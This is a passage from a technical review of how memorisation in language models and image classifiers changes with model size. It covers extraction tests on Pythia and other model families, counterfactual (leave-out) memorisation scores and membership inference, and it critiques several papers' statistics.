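The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the losses to expect between models of the same size. The loss between their first two training runs was 18% with exact copies removed, 26% with the filter for shared stretches of 20 tokens, and 15% with the stricter filter for stretches of ten. All three rates exceed the 4 to 12% losses between Pythia sizes. Ordinary memorised samples should vary less than these removed sequences, but even a 12% loss may have nothing to do with size.

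A proper test would take the samples that one model memorises and compare how many a second model of the same size lacks with how many a larger model lacks. Suppose one run of a 410M model memorises 1,000 samples, and a second 410M run with a different seed lacks 100 of them. If a larger model lacks 60, it has lost fewer than chance alone produces at the smaller size, and there is no sign that it forgets more. If it lacks 200, the additional 100 need explaining. The experimenters would repeat this over many pairs of runs, increasing model size by the same ratio at each step, to see whether the excess grows with model size.

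Several runs at each size would also help identify the individual samples whose memorisation really depends on model size. A sample that nine of ten small runs memorise and only one of ten large runs does is a much better candidate than one that differs between two single runs. Even so, a search through many samples will find some false cases. If a sample has an even chance of being memorised at either size, the probability that five small runs all memorise it and five large runs all miss it is 1 in 1,024. Among 100,000 such samples, about 100 would show this pattern by luck. Choosing candidates using half of the runs and checking them on the other half would help rule these out, because both sizes should memorise them about equally often in the second half.

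The extra Pythia runs by van der Wal and colleagues, who suggest memorisation as one use for them, would allow a first version of this experiment. The public list of samples does not fit the new seeds, so the experimenters would have to pick passages directly from the documents and test the same passages on every run. The results would cover only models up to 410M parameters, but the largest pairwise losses in Pythia are between 6.9B and 12B.

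## What kinds of text larger models newly memorise

Compared with a smaller Pythia model, a larger one gains more memorised sequences than it loses, so the mix of memorised text changes mainly because of the added sequences. Prashanth and colleagues sorted every memorised sequence in the public lists for the deduplicated Pythia models into one of three kinds.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

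Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies in the training data, such as a Bible passage on who will not inherit the kingdom of God, which has 175 copies. Reconstruction covers rarer sequences that repeat a short pattern or count upwards, such as a list of the numbers from 181 to 202, which has two copies. Recollection covers everything else, including a passage from Luke's Gospel about a narrow door, which has four copies.

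The cut-off of six copies is based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is for a given model. Among sequences with few copies, those that Pythia 12B had memorised differed clearly in perplexity from those it had not. The difference peaked at six copies and almost disappeared for heavily duplicated text. Prashanth and colleagues also tried cut-offs at more than one and more than ten copies, but these generally worked no better. Any cut-off separates some texts with similar numbers of copies. With this one, a legal passage with five copies counts as recollection, while a biblical list of tribes with seven counts as recitation.

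| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Recollection as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 410M | 690,726 | 46,076 | 74,238 | 9.2% |
| 1B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 | 52,416 | 161,620 | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

The counts are the published ones, and the last column is calculated from them. The paper reports that recollection rises from 4.49% at 70M to 11.34% at 12B, but its own counts give 13.3% at 12B. The printed figure would mean that the share fell between 6.9B and 12B, when it kept rising. The same row gives reconstruction as 4.10% instead of 2.9%, which probably explains the "sudden increase" in reconstruction that the paper reports late in the 12B model's training. The number of reconstructed sequences grows by about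 8,000 between consecutive tested checkpoints, including the last two.

From 70M to 12B parameters, recollection grows 13.5-fold, recitation 4.3-fold and reconstruction 1.8-fold. Most of the growth in reconstruction comes before 1B, so fairly small models can already continue simple patterns about as well as large ones. Recollection grows fastest but starts from a very low base, so it accounts for only 16% of the net increase in memorised sequences. Recitation accounts for 82%, so a typical newly memorised sequence is still a passage with many copies.

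Prashanth and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to memorise rarer sequences. This description is right, but larger models need no special ability with rare text for it to hold. Suppose that each model memorises every sequence up to some level of difficulty, and that this level rises with model size. Small models already memorise much of the easiest, most duplicated text, so the sequences that larger models add come increasingly from rarer text.

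### How rare the recollected sequences are

Recollection covers the memorised samples that the other categories' rules don't catch, so it includes any that those rules wrongly miss. In one published example, a function called mode_custom_5 returns item 5 of a list, and the next function, mode_custom_6, returns item 6. A person would call that a template, but the automatic rules missed it. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of such patterns. Some of the growth in recollection may therefore come from larger models completing more complicated templates.

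Counting exact copies also understates how often a model has been trained on a text, because near-copies contribute to memorisation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) inserted artificial sequences into training data and measured how well a test could tell them from unseen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One exact copy gave 0.59, ten versions with about a third of the tokens replaced gave 0.68, and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Bible verses exist in many translations and courts quote the same statutes with different numbering, so a legal or biblical passage with four exact copies may have hundreds of near-copies.

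A continuation can also be ordinary enough for a model to produce it in many contexts. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test for this. They split a training text into a prompt p and a continuation s, and compute the probability P(s | p) that the model produces s after its true prompt. They then estimate P(s), the average probability of s after 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the training data. The text counts as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

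P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n

Here m is a minimum probability, set at 0.0001 for continuations of 50 tokens, and n is the average ratio for continuations known to be easy to predict. If the model would produce s after almost any prompt, the ratio is low and the text fails the test.

Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to OPT models from 125M to 13B parameters and to Llama models up to 13B. With larger models, more texts met the first condition and more met both, but the share of texts meeting the first condition that also met the second generally fell. Around 40% of 1,000 sequences that each occur once in the Pile were statistically common. So larger models may seem to memorise more rare text partly because they are better at producing ordinary text.

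The size trend is less certain than the general point because n differs for each model. The first condition is also very lenient. A text that barely meets it has a numerator 10,000 times smaller than that of a text the model reproduces with near certainty. An uncommon text may therefore fail the ratio test because the model has learned it poorly.

### Six model families compared

The team that sorted Pythia's sequences into score bands later tested 20 models from six families in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026). The families were Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA, and StarCoder, which was trained only on code. For each family, the team sampled 300,000 sequences from each source in the training data, such as GitHub or Wikipedia, and applied the exact 32-token test.

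They describe the memorisation rate as rising nearly log-linearly with model size, that is, in roughly a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale. Their counts fit this only loosely. Pythia goes from 2,278 memorised sequences at 160M to 8,368 at 1B, but only to 10,647 at 12B. The last step, from 6.9B to 12B, adds 1%, whereas the lists for the full training data grow by 11%. Drawing equal samples from large and small sources may account for part of this difference. On the same logarithmic scale, OLMo 2's count grows faster at larger sizes, from 39,219 at 1B to 69,080 at 13B and 96,284 at 32B.

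Memorisation rates differ between model families by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder memorised nearly 10% of its sequences, and the first OLMo generation had the lowest rate. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of size, because StarCoder is a code model tested on code, while OLMo is a general model tested largely on prose. The families also split text into tokens differently, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that models with larger token vocabularies memorise significantly more sequences.

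Chen and colleagues attribute OLMo's low rate partly to its larger training corpus, and an experiment supports this. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1B and 8B parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, into which they inserted chosen texts between 0 and 256 times, assigning the number of copies at random. For a given number of copies, the models memorised a text less well when the corpus was larger. Random assignment matters because people tend to copy simple texts more. In ordinary training data, as Wei and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated.

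Within families, the kind of text changes with size. Chen and colleagues separate free text, meaning ordinary prose, from structural text such as code and from semi-structural text such as legal documents. These are the shares of free text among fully memorised sequences:

| Family | Smallest model listed | Largest model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 5.5% (1B) | 8.6% (12B) |
| OLMo 1 | 10.6% (1B) | 15.7% (7B) |
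| OLMo 2 | 45.6% (7B) | 48.1% (32B) |
| OLMo 3 | 44.7% (7B) | 47.7% (32B) |
| OpenLLaMA | 21.9% (3B) | 28.1% (13B) |

The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact shares, because the paper's detailed counts reproduce the OLMo 2 shares only if free text includes a collection of mathematical code that the paper treats as structural for OLMo 1. DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, is a cleaner indicator. It supplies 4.6% of the sequences memorised by OLMo 2 at 1B and 13.1% at 32B.

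Larger models memorise more code than smaller ones. In Pythia, GitHub's share of memorised sequences falls from 91.4% at 160M to 78.7% at 12B, but the number of memorised GitHub sequences quadruples, from 2,082 to 8,380. From 1B to 12B, code still accounts for 64% of the net increase in memorised sequences, and general web pages account for 27%. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more prose because they understand language better. A simpler possibility is that small models have already memorised most of the easy code in the sample.

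The same study finds that larger models have a lower frequency threshold, meaning that the average token frequency of memorised sequences tends to fall as models in a family grow. This average is based on how often each token in a sequence occurs in the training data, not on how often the whole sequence occurs. Memorised and unmemorised sequences overlap heavily on this measure, so the threshold is not a strict cut-off. The numbers are approximate because the search tool splits text into tokens differently from most of the models.

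### How little of the prompt is enough

The exact test treats all memorised sequences alike. Chen and colleagues separate them with a compression ratio, which measures how much of the prompt the model needs:

compression ratio = (fewest prompt tokens that still produce the full continuation) ÷ (tokens in the original prompt)

If 12 of the 32 prompt tokens are enough to reproduce the sequence, the ratio is 12 ÷ 32 = 0.375. For Pythia and StarCoder the ratio is often 0.5 or below, so half the prompt is enough. The ratio generally falls as model size increases, which suggests that larger models memorise more sequences and need fewer prompt tokens to reproduce them. It often stops falling between about 7B and 13B, then falls again at 32B. Chen and colleagues interpret the plateau as a limit on how firmly models of that size memorise.

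The averages cannot establish such a limit, because each covers a different set of sequences. Suppose a smaller model memorises 1,000 sequences with an average ratio of 0.5. A larger model needs less prompt for all of them, averaging 0.45, but also memorises 200 harder sequences at 0.75. Its overall average is (1,000 × 0.45 + 200 × 0.75) ÷ 1,200 = 0.5, the same as the smaller model's, so the average doesn't show the improvement. Comparing the same sequences across model sizes would avoid this problem.

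### Frequency, repetition, perplexity and entropy

Zhang and colleagues looked at the properties of memorised text more directly. They divided their samples into a memorised group, with scores above 0.5, and an unmemorised group, and then plotted the score against each property within each group. For Pythia 12B, the average scores changed as follows:

| Property | Memorised group | Unmemorised group |
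|---|---|---|
| Average token frequency, from 0 to 8 | 0.80 to 0.71 | 0.15 to 0.05, then up to 0.40 |
| Repetition count, from 0 to 60 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.18 to 0 |
| Prompt perplexity, increasing | sharp fall | sharp fall |

They conclude that frequency and repetition have little effect on memorised samples and a large effect on the others. But the groups are defined by the score itself, so if a property causes samples to be memorised, those samples move from one group to the other, and neither curve shows this.

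Suppose every sample scores either 1 or 0.1, and that 10% of samples with few repetitions score 1, compared with 90% of samples with many. Repetition then raises the average score from 0.19 to 0.91. But if the samples are split into memorised (those scoring 1) and unmemorised (those scoring 0.1), each group's average is the same at every level of repetition, so both curves are flat. This example roughly resembles the scores Chen and colleagues found, which were concentrated near zero with a sharp spike at 1.

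Selection can even produce a slope in the wrong direction. Scores in the unmemorised group fall from 0.18 to 0 as repetition increases, probably because most of the heavily repeated samples have moved into the memorised group, leaving a few that are unusually hard to memorise. Measuring the causal effect of repetition requires a curve over all samples, or an experiment like *Hubble* that sets the number of copies in advance.

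A similar problem affects a test in which Zhang and colleagues altered the prompts. Replacing 30 of the 32 prompt tokens lowered scores by 0.6 in the memorised group and by 0.01 in the other group, whose scores started near zero and could hardly fall. The difference is therefore weaker evidence than they suggest that memorised samples are fragile.

Their results on entropy seem to contradict other work. Entropy is low when a text uses a few tokens over and over, and high when its tokens are varied:

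H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the text made up of token v. It also sets a limit on how far a code that handles one token at a time can compress the text, so low entropy means high compressibility. Zhang and colleagues convert entropy into a redundancy score and report that 79% of memorised samples have low redundancy. Taken literally, this says that models prefer to memorise varied text that compresses badly, the opposite of what Borkar and colleagues found.

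A sign error probably explains the conflict. Redundancy is normally 1 − H ÷ log₂|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so it falls as entropy rises. The paper's formula omits the minus sign in H, so its score rises with entropy. The reported averages, 4.15 for the 70M model's memorised samples and 4.45 for the 12B model's, are also impossible as redundancies, since neither version of the formula can exceed 2. They are plausible as entropies, which can be at most 5 bits for a 32-token prompt. On this reading, most memorised samples are repetitive and easy to compress, and larger models add more varied text, which agrees with the growth of recollection and free text.

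### Documents memorised after one pass

The models discussed so far have at most 32B parameters. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models with up to 405B parameters: TinyLlama at 1B, Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. They put long Wikipedia pages into four groups of 200. The models trained on one group once, another four times and a third six times, but never on the fourth, which served as a control. A page counted as memorised if the model, prompted with its beginning, produced its last 50 tokens exactly.

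Models from 1B to 13B memorised under 1% of the pages on average, even after six passes. The 70B models memorised 47% (Llama 2) and 67% (Llama 3.1) after six passes, and about 5%, or ten pages in 200, after a single pass. Singh and colleagues call this "catastrophic memorisation" and suggest that it begins above a certain model size. The 405B model could complete over 10% of the control pages before the experiment began.

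Wikipedia was in Llama 3.1's original training data, and almost certainly in Llama 2's, so the single pass in this experiment repeated text the models had already been trained on. The control group shows that the 70B models could not already complete many of these pages, but earlier training may have brought them close to doing so. The 5% therefore reflects the effect of one additional exposure, and the rate could well be lower for pages a model has not been trained on before.

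The comparison between sizes is also weakened because all the models used the same batch size and the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Suitable values for both usually vary with model size. The 405B model memorised new pages more slowly than the 70B models, and Singh and colleagues attribute this to the shared settings, which may also have affected the jump between 13B and 70B. The 405B result also comes from one run, compared with three for each 70B model and five for each smaller model.

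The jump also does not require a threshold, because exact matching magnifies small improvements per token. If the per-token success rate rose from 0.90 to 0.985, the share of 50-token matches would rise from 0.5% to 47%. Without a model between 13B and 70B, it is also unclear whether the change is gradual.

A different training loss can also prevent this kind of memorisation in large models. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens of each text out of the error calculation so that the model never learns to predict them from that text. Memorisation fell to about the level of the control pages. *Apertus* (2025) reports that 8B- and 70B-parameter models trained with this loss from the start showed no more overlap with inserted book passages than with unrelated ones, even after 128 exposures.

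### Frequent text that models miss and rare text they reproduce

The number of copies of a sequence in the training data and the size of the model leave many individual cases of memorisation unexplained. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* notes that models generate duplicated sequences far less often than they would if they memorised perfectly. In Prashanth and colleagues' regressions, extra copies made memorisation more likely for sequences with fewer than six copies, but made little difference beyond that.

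Models probably miss some frequent sequences because their prompts are ambiguous. If a standard file header precedes one continuation in 600 files and another in 400, greedy decoding should give the first every time, so the second fails the test despite its 400 copies. This explanation is consistent with the regressions, in which an unusual prompt makes memorisation more likely outside reconstruction, presumably because it leads to only one continuation. None of these studies measures how many misses arise this way.

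A sequence's structure also affects whether it is memorised, but the effect seems to depend on model size. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measures how complex a sequence is in the model's internal representation. At moderate levels of duplication, larger models are less likely to memorise complex sequences than simple ones, while small models tend to memorise the complex ones. The study counts only exact duplicates, so near-copies could be distorting the pattern.

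The memorisation of rare sequences is harder to explain. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines text that the open model Comma generates without a prompt, and finds 1,767 outputs that copy at least 50 tokens in a row from the training data. In 40% of them, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied stretch occur at least 100 times in that data, but in 18% they occur only once. Near-copies, unrecognised templates and ordinary phrasing could explain part of that 18%. The point in training at which a sequence appears, and what the model trains on afterwards, may explain more of it.

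Known properties of a text are also poor predictors of which rare sequences a model will memorise. Prashanth and colleagues used regressions to predict memorisation from each sequence's number of copies, perplexity, compressibility and token frequencies. On rare sequences without a template, the predictions had low precision, meaning that many of the sequences predicted to be memorised were not.

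## Memorisation measured by leaving a sample out

An extraction test cannot show whether a model needed to train on a sample in order to complete it, but comparing models trained with and without the sample can. In 2019 Vitaly Feldman turned this comparison into a score for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes:

Feldman score = P(correct on the sample, trained with it) − P(correct on the sample, trained without it)

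Each probability is the share of correct answers over many training runs with different seeds. A score near 1 means the model gets the sample right only if it has trained on it. A score near 0 can mean either that the model gets the sample right without training on it or that it still gets the sample wrong after training on it. For an image classifier, the score measures memorisation of the label, so a network may have memorised that a blurred photograph is labelled "shark" without being able to reproduce any of the photograph.

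### Estimating the score with random subsets

Taken literally, the definition requires a separate set of training runs for every sample. CIFAR-100, a standard test collection, has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. Estimating each score to within about 0.1 takes around 100 runs without each image, or five million in total. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, wanted the scores in order to test whether memorising rare images improves accuracy on new ones. They made the estimate affordable by leaving out many samples at once:

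1. Draw t random subsets of the training data, each containing m of the n samples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each sample, separate the models that trained on it from those that did not.
4. Find the share of correct answers in each group, and subtract the second share from the first.

The table below gives invented results for ten models, each trained on 70% of the data, and two images.

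| Model | Trained on image A? | Correct on A? | Trained on image B? | Correct on B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

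Six of the seven models that trained on image A got it right, as did one of the three that did not train on it. The score for A is 6/7 − 1/3 ≈ 0.52. Every model got image B right, so its score is 7/7 − 3/3 = 0. The same ten models would give a score for every other image in the collection, because each image was in the training set of some models and not others.

Ten models are far too few in practice. If one more of the three models without image A had been right, the score would have dropped to 0.19. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of an estimate is at most

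1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. They used subsets of 70%, so p = 0.3, with 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The formula then puts the typical error below about 0.035 and 0.05.

Random subsets also change what the score measures when a sample has near-copies. Suppose a model always gets a sample right if it trained on the sample or any of its k near-copies, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Under the original definition the score is zero, because removing the sample leaves the near-copies in place. But if each random subset contains a share r of the data, the near-copies are sometimes missing too, and the score is about (1 − r)ᵏ. With one near-copy, the score is about 0.3 for subsets of 70% and 0.75 for subsets of 25%. Scores from studies with different subset sizes are therefore not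 directly comparable.

The score also describes a training procedure rather than any one trained model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* notes this limitation in many earlier methods.

### Average scores in larger image classifiers

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated the score for classifiers of different sizes. Their main experiment used ResNets, a family of image networks, with 8, 14, 20, 32, 44, 56 and 110 layers. For each depth they trained 400 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. Each image's score therefore compares about 280 models that trained on it with about 120 that did not. This averages out most of the random variation between training runs, which the Pythia comparisons could not do because they had only one run per size.

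The average score rises with depth up to 20 layers and then falls slightly. Accuracy on included images at first rises faster than accuracy on excluded ones. It then levels off at about 100% while accuracy on excluded images keeps improving, so the difference shrinks.

An excluded image is simply a new image to the model, so the average score is close to the usual gap between training and test accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues also report these accuracies for each depth:

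| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| 14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| 32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| 44 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| 56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points |

Here the gap is widest at depths between 32 and 56 layers, rather than at 20. This is probably because these models trained on all the images instead of 70% of them, so a network needed more layers to fit them. If so, the depth at which average memorisation peaks in ResNets depends on the amount of training data.

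On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues used five sizes of MobileNet, another family of image networks, and the average score rose with model size. None of the five fitted all its training images, so accuracy on included images could still rise. The opposite trends on the two collections thus have the same explanation. The average score should also fall once ImageNet models are large enough, but the experiment did not include models of that size.

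### Individual images across model sizes

The average score changes little, but individual scores change more, in both directions. As the networks grow, more images have scores close to 0 and more have scores close to 1. Lukasik and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, with MobileNets as well as ResNets, and when they made a 32-layer ResNet wider instead of deeper. Many images that a small network memorises have low scores in a large one, while other images have high scores only in the large one.

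They sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how the score changes as the model grows from 8 to 110 layers, ignoring changes smaller than a set tolerance. "Cap-shaped" means the score rises and then falls.

| Trajectory | Share at tolerance 0.05 | Share at tolerance 0.10 | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% | easy, with a clear label |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% | mislabelled, or with several valid labels |
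| Cap-shaped | 31.6% | 18.7% | hard, with a correct label |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% | hard, with a correct label |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% | – |

The published predictions for individual images show how these patterns arise. Both the 20-layer and the 110-layer network give the correct label for one porcupine image a probability of 0.98, so its score stays near zero. For an image labelled "plain", the 20-layer network gives that label a probability of 0.22 and ranks "caterpillar" higher, while the 110-layer network gives "plain" 0.86. For an image labelled "willow tree", the probability of that label falls from 0.74 in the smaller network to 0.20 in the larger one, which ranks "forest" higher, and "forest" is arguably also correct.

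The 20-layer network already fits all three images when it trains on them, so these must be predictions from models trained without them. The score is then roughly one minus the probability of the given label. As the network grows, the score falls from 0.78 to 0.14 for the plain and rises from 0.26 to 0.80 for the willow tree. The larger network still labels the plain correctly, but it no longer has to train on the picture to do so. A fall in the Feldman score therefore differs from the loss of a sample between two Pythia sizes, where the larger model fails to reproduce the sample.

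Lukasik and colleagues suggest that small networks tend to predict whichever valid label for an image is easier to learn, while larger networks shift towards the harder one. A larger network therefore needs to memorise the image's label if the dataset uses the easier one, but can increasingly predict it without training on that image if the dataset uses the harder one.

They illustrated the decline for hard, correctly labelled images with an artificial problem, in which two classes of points lie in concentric circles and one class has a few stray points in the centre. They left out one stray point and trained networks of two sizes. The larger network, with four hidden layers, formed one connected region that covered both the remaining stray points and the missing one. The smaller network, with one hidden layer, formed separate regions around the remaining stray points, and these more often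 did not cover the missing one. The missing point's memorisation score was therefore lower for the larger network.

The descriptions of typical images are based on a few examples of each kind, many chosen because their scores changed most or least, so they do not show that 29.8% of CIFAR-100 has doubtful labels. Some images have increasing scores only because the smallest networks cannot reliably fit them. For example, suppose neither an 8-layer nor a 110-layer network ever predicts an image's label correctly without training on that image. If the 8-layer network gets it right in half of the runs that include the image and the 110-layer network gets it right in all of them, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.

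### How far to trust the trajectory shares

The shares depend heavily on the tolerance. For example, an image whose score rises by 0.40 up to 32 layers and then falls by 0.07 would count as cap-shaped at a tolerance of 0.05, but as increasing at 0.10, because the fall is smaller than the tolerance. Such cases probably explain why the increasing share grows when the tolerance is looser.

Random error matters too, because Lukasik and colleagues trained 400 models per size where Feldman and Zhang trained thousands. If every model trained on an image gets it right, and so do half of the 120 models not trained on it, the standard error of the image's score is √(0.25 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.046. The difference between two sizes then has a standard error of about 0.065 if the runs are independent. Even if the true score is the same at both sizes, the estimates will differ by more than 0.05 in about 44% of comparisons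 and by more than 0.10 in about 12%. Comparing seven sizes creates more chances of a false rise or fall. Easy images have much smaller errors. The shares at 0.10 are therefore more reliable, though some of the cap-shaped trajectories may still be noise.

The counts in the preprint by Lukasik and colleagues do not support its abstract, which says that larger models memorise most samples less and that the rest have cap-shaped or increasing trajectories. The abstract of the 2024 journal version repeats this claim. Decreasing trajectories are the rarest of the four named kinds at both tolerances. Together with cap-shaped trajectories, which also fall eventually, they account for 46% of images at the tighter tolerance and 29% at the looser one. Excluding images with constant scores raises these figures to 61% and 48%, so the two kinds form a majority only at the tighter tolerance and only after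 this exclusion.

The abstract's claim may include decreases of any size, even those too small to measure reliably for a single image. Lukasik and colleagues write in an appendix to the preprint that in most cases scores do not change significantly with depth, which fits the counts better. On CIFAR-100, the average score falls slightly beyond 20 layers, but a steady decline is not typical of individual images.

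### Why cheaper measures miss these patterns

Training hundreds of models for each size takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for measures that need only one training run. Lukasik and colleagues tested two: the average probability that the model gives the correct label over the course of training, and prediction depth, the earliest layer after which the predictions read off from every later layer agree. Both tend to be related to the Feldman score within a given model, and the correlation for prediction depth exceeds 0.7 at every network depth.

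Neither measure showed the split towards 0 and 1, and both changed much less between small and large networks than the Feldman score did. A correlation within one model shows that a measure ranks images in roughly the right order, but not that it will change in the right direction as the model grows.

A likely reason for the failure is that both measures come from a model that trained on the image, so they capture how easily the model fits the label rather than what it would have predicted without training on that image. Suppose a small network learns a wrong label after 100 of 450 passes through the data and a large one learns it after 60, and in both cases the probability of that label jumps from 0 to 1. The average probability over training is then 0.78 for the small network and 0.87 for the large one, which makes the image look easier and less memorised in the large network. But large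 networks that never trained on the image may be better than small ones at recognising what it really shows, so they give the wrong label less often and the Feldman score rises.

Feldman and Zhang had tried a different shortcut. They trained a ResNet once on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer fixed, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The fixed layers had already trained on every image, so no image was fully left out. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation happens in the earlier layers. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) seeks a substitute measure for models that generate images.

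### Leaving documents out of language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the same idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They used per-token accuracy instead of a correct label. This is the share of tokens in a document that the model ranks first when given the true preceding text. A document's counterfactual memorisation is its average accuracy under models that trained on it minus its average accuracy under models that did not.

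They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and English Wikipedia. For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112M parameters on random 25% subsets, so about 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not. Document rankings from separate groups of models began to agree closely at around 96 models per group. Training and validation accuracy differ by 16 to 17 percentage points in all three collections, so the average score should be about 0.16 to 0.17 in each.

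Unusual text had the highest scores. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, and a recipe with a long list of ingredients scored 0.58. A report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options, identical apart from the company and the figures, scored only about 0.036 because the models predicted each one well even without training on it. Some badly formatted or foreign-language documents also had low scores, because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them. Scores were highest for documents of intermediate difficulty.

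About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. The (1 − r)ᵏ formula predicts a negative correlation. With 25% subsets, it predicts that the score falls from 0.75 with one near-copy to 0.24 with five and 0.06 with ten. Extraction tests show the opposite relationship, with measured memorisation rising as the number of duplicates increases.

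Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues used a single model size, so their results cannot show how these scores change as language models grow. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on models of different sizes in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10M and 1B parameters on random halves of sets of web pages, then tested whether a model's loss (its prediction error) on a page reveals whether the page was in its training data. The test compares that loss with the losses of 128 other models, only some of which were trained on the page.

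They measure success by AUC, the probability that a page from the training data looks more like training data than a page from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10M | 0.592 |
| 85M | 0.699 |
| 140M | 0.683 |
| 302M | 0.689 |
| 489M | 0.547 |
| 604M | 0.654 |
| 1,018M | 0.553 |

There is no steady trend with model size. Each model trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones also had more data, and Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues had expected the AUC to stay roughly constant. The drop at 489M and the partial recovery at 604M suggest that details of training matter at least as much as size. The number of passes certainly matters. In a separate test of a 44M model, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it. These figures summarise whole datasets, so they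 cannot be used to track individual pages. Attack success also did not correlate with extraction.

*TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison that needs much less compute because it uses only two models, trained on complementary halves of the data, so that exactly one of them has trained on any given sample. The difference between the models on that sample is an unbiased estimate of its counterfactual effect, meaning it is correct on average over many pairs, but the estimate from one pair is very noisy. Two runs per model size could therefore show how average counterfactual memorisation changes with size, but sorting individual texts into rising and falling trajectories would still take many runs.

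### More extractable, less counterfactually memorised

The extraction rate depends only on models that trained on the sample, while counterfactual memorisation also depends on models that did not. If both kinds of model get better at completing the sample, but those that did not train on it improve more, the sample becomes more extractable and less counterfactually memorised. In the invented examples below, each figure is the probability that a model completes the text exactly, and the score is the probability for models that trained on the text minus the probability for models that did not.

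| Text | Small model: with, without | Score | Large model: with, without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice with many copies | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Table that follows a complex pattern | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Anecdote that occurs once | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40, 0.00 | 0.40 |

All three texts become more extractable in the large model. The score for the table falls because the large model can learn most of the table's pattern from other data. The score for the anecdote rises because no other text contains the same details. Counting extractable samples would not show this difference.

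Real examples of the first kind are common, such as the texts that models could still complete in the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues. When *Train Once, Answer All* repeated that experiment, many of the texts that the original model completed were licences and other boilerplate. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how every training sample affects a small language model's predictions on every other sample. Near-duplicates greatly reduced a sample's effect on itself, but the model could still reproduce the sample exactly or almost exactly, so a text with a low counterfactual score can still leak.

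Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found that switching between the two approaches can reverse the order in which a model seems to memorise its samples. They trained Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial language with known grammar rules and followed three strings of different frequency. Under a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string first, at the sixth pass through the data, and the others at the tenth and twelfth. When they instead counted a string as memorised once the model did better on it than a model trained without it, the rarest string came first and the most frequent last. The most frequent string shares more grammar rules with other strings, so a model can learn to predict it well without training on it.

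Ghosh and colleagues compare this to an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed more of it beforehand, so needs to memorise less to recite it. Similarly, a larger language model that has learned more of the underlying patterns may reproduce more text even though its output depends less on having seen each sample.

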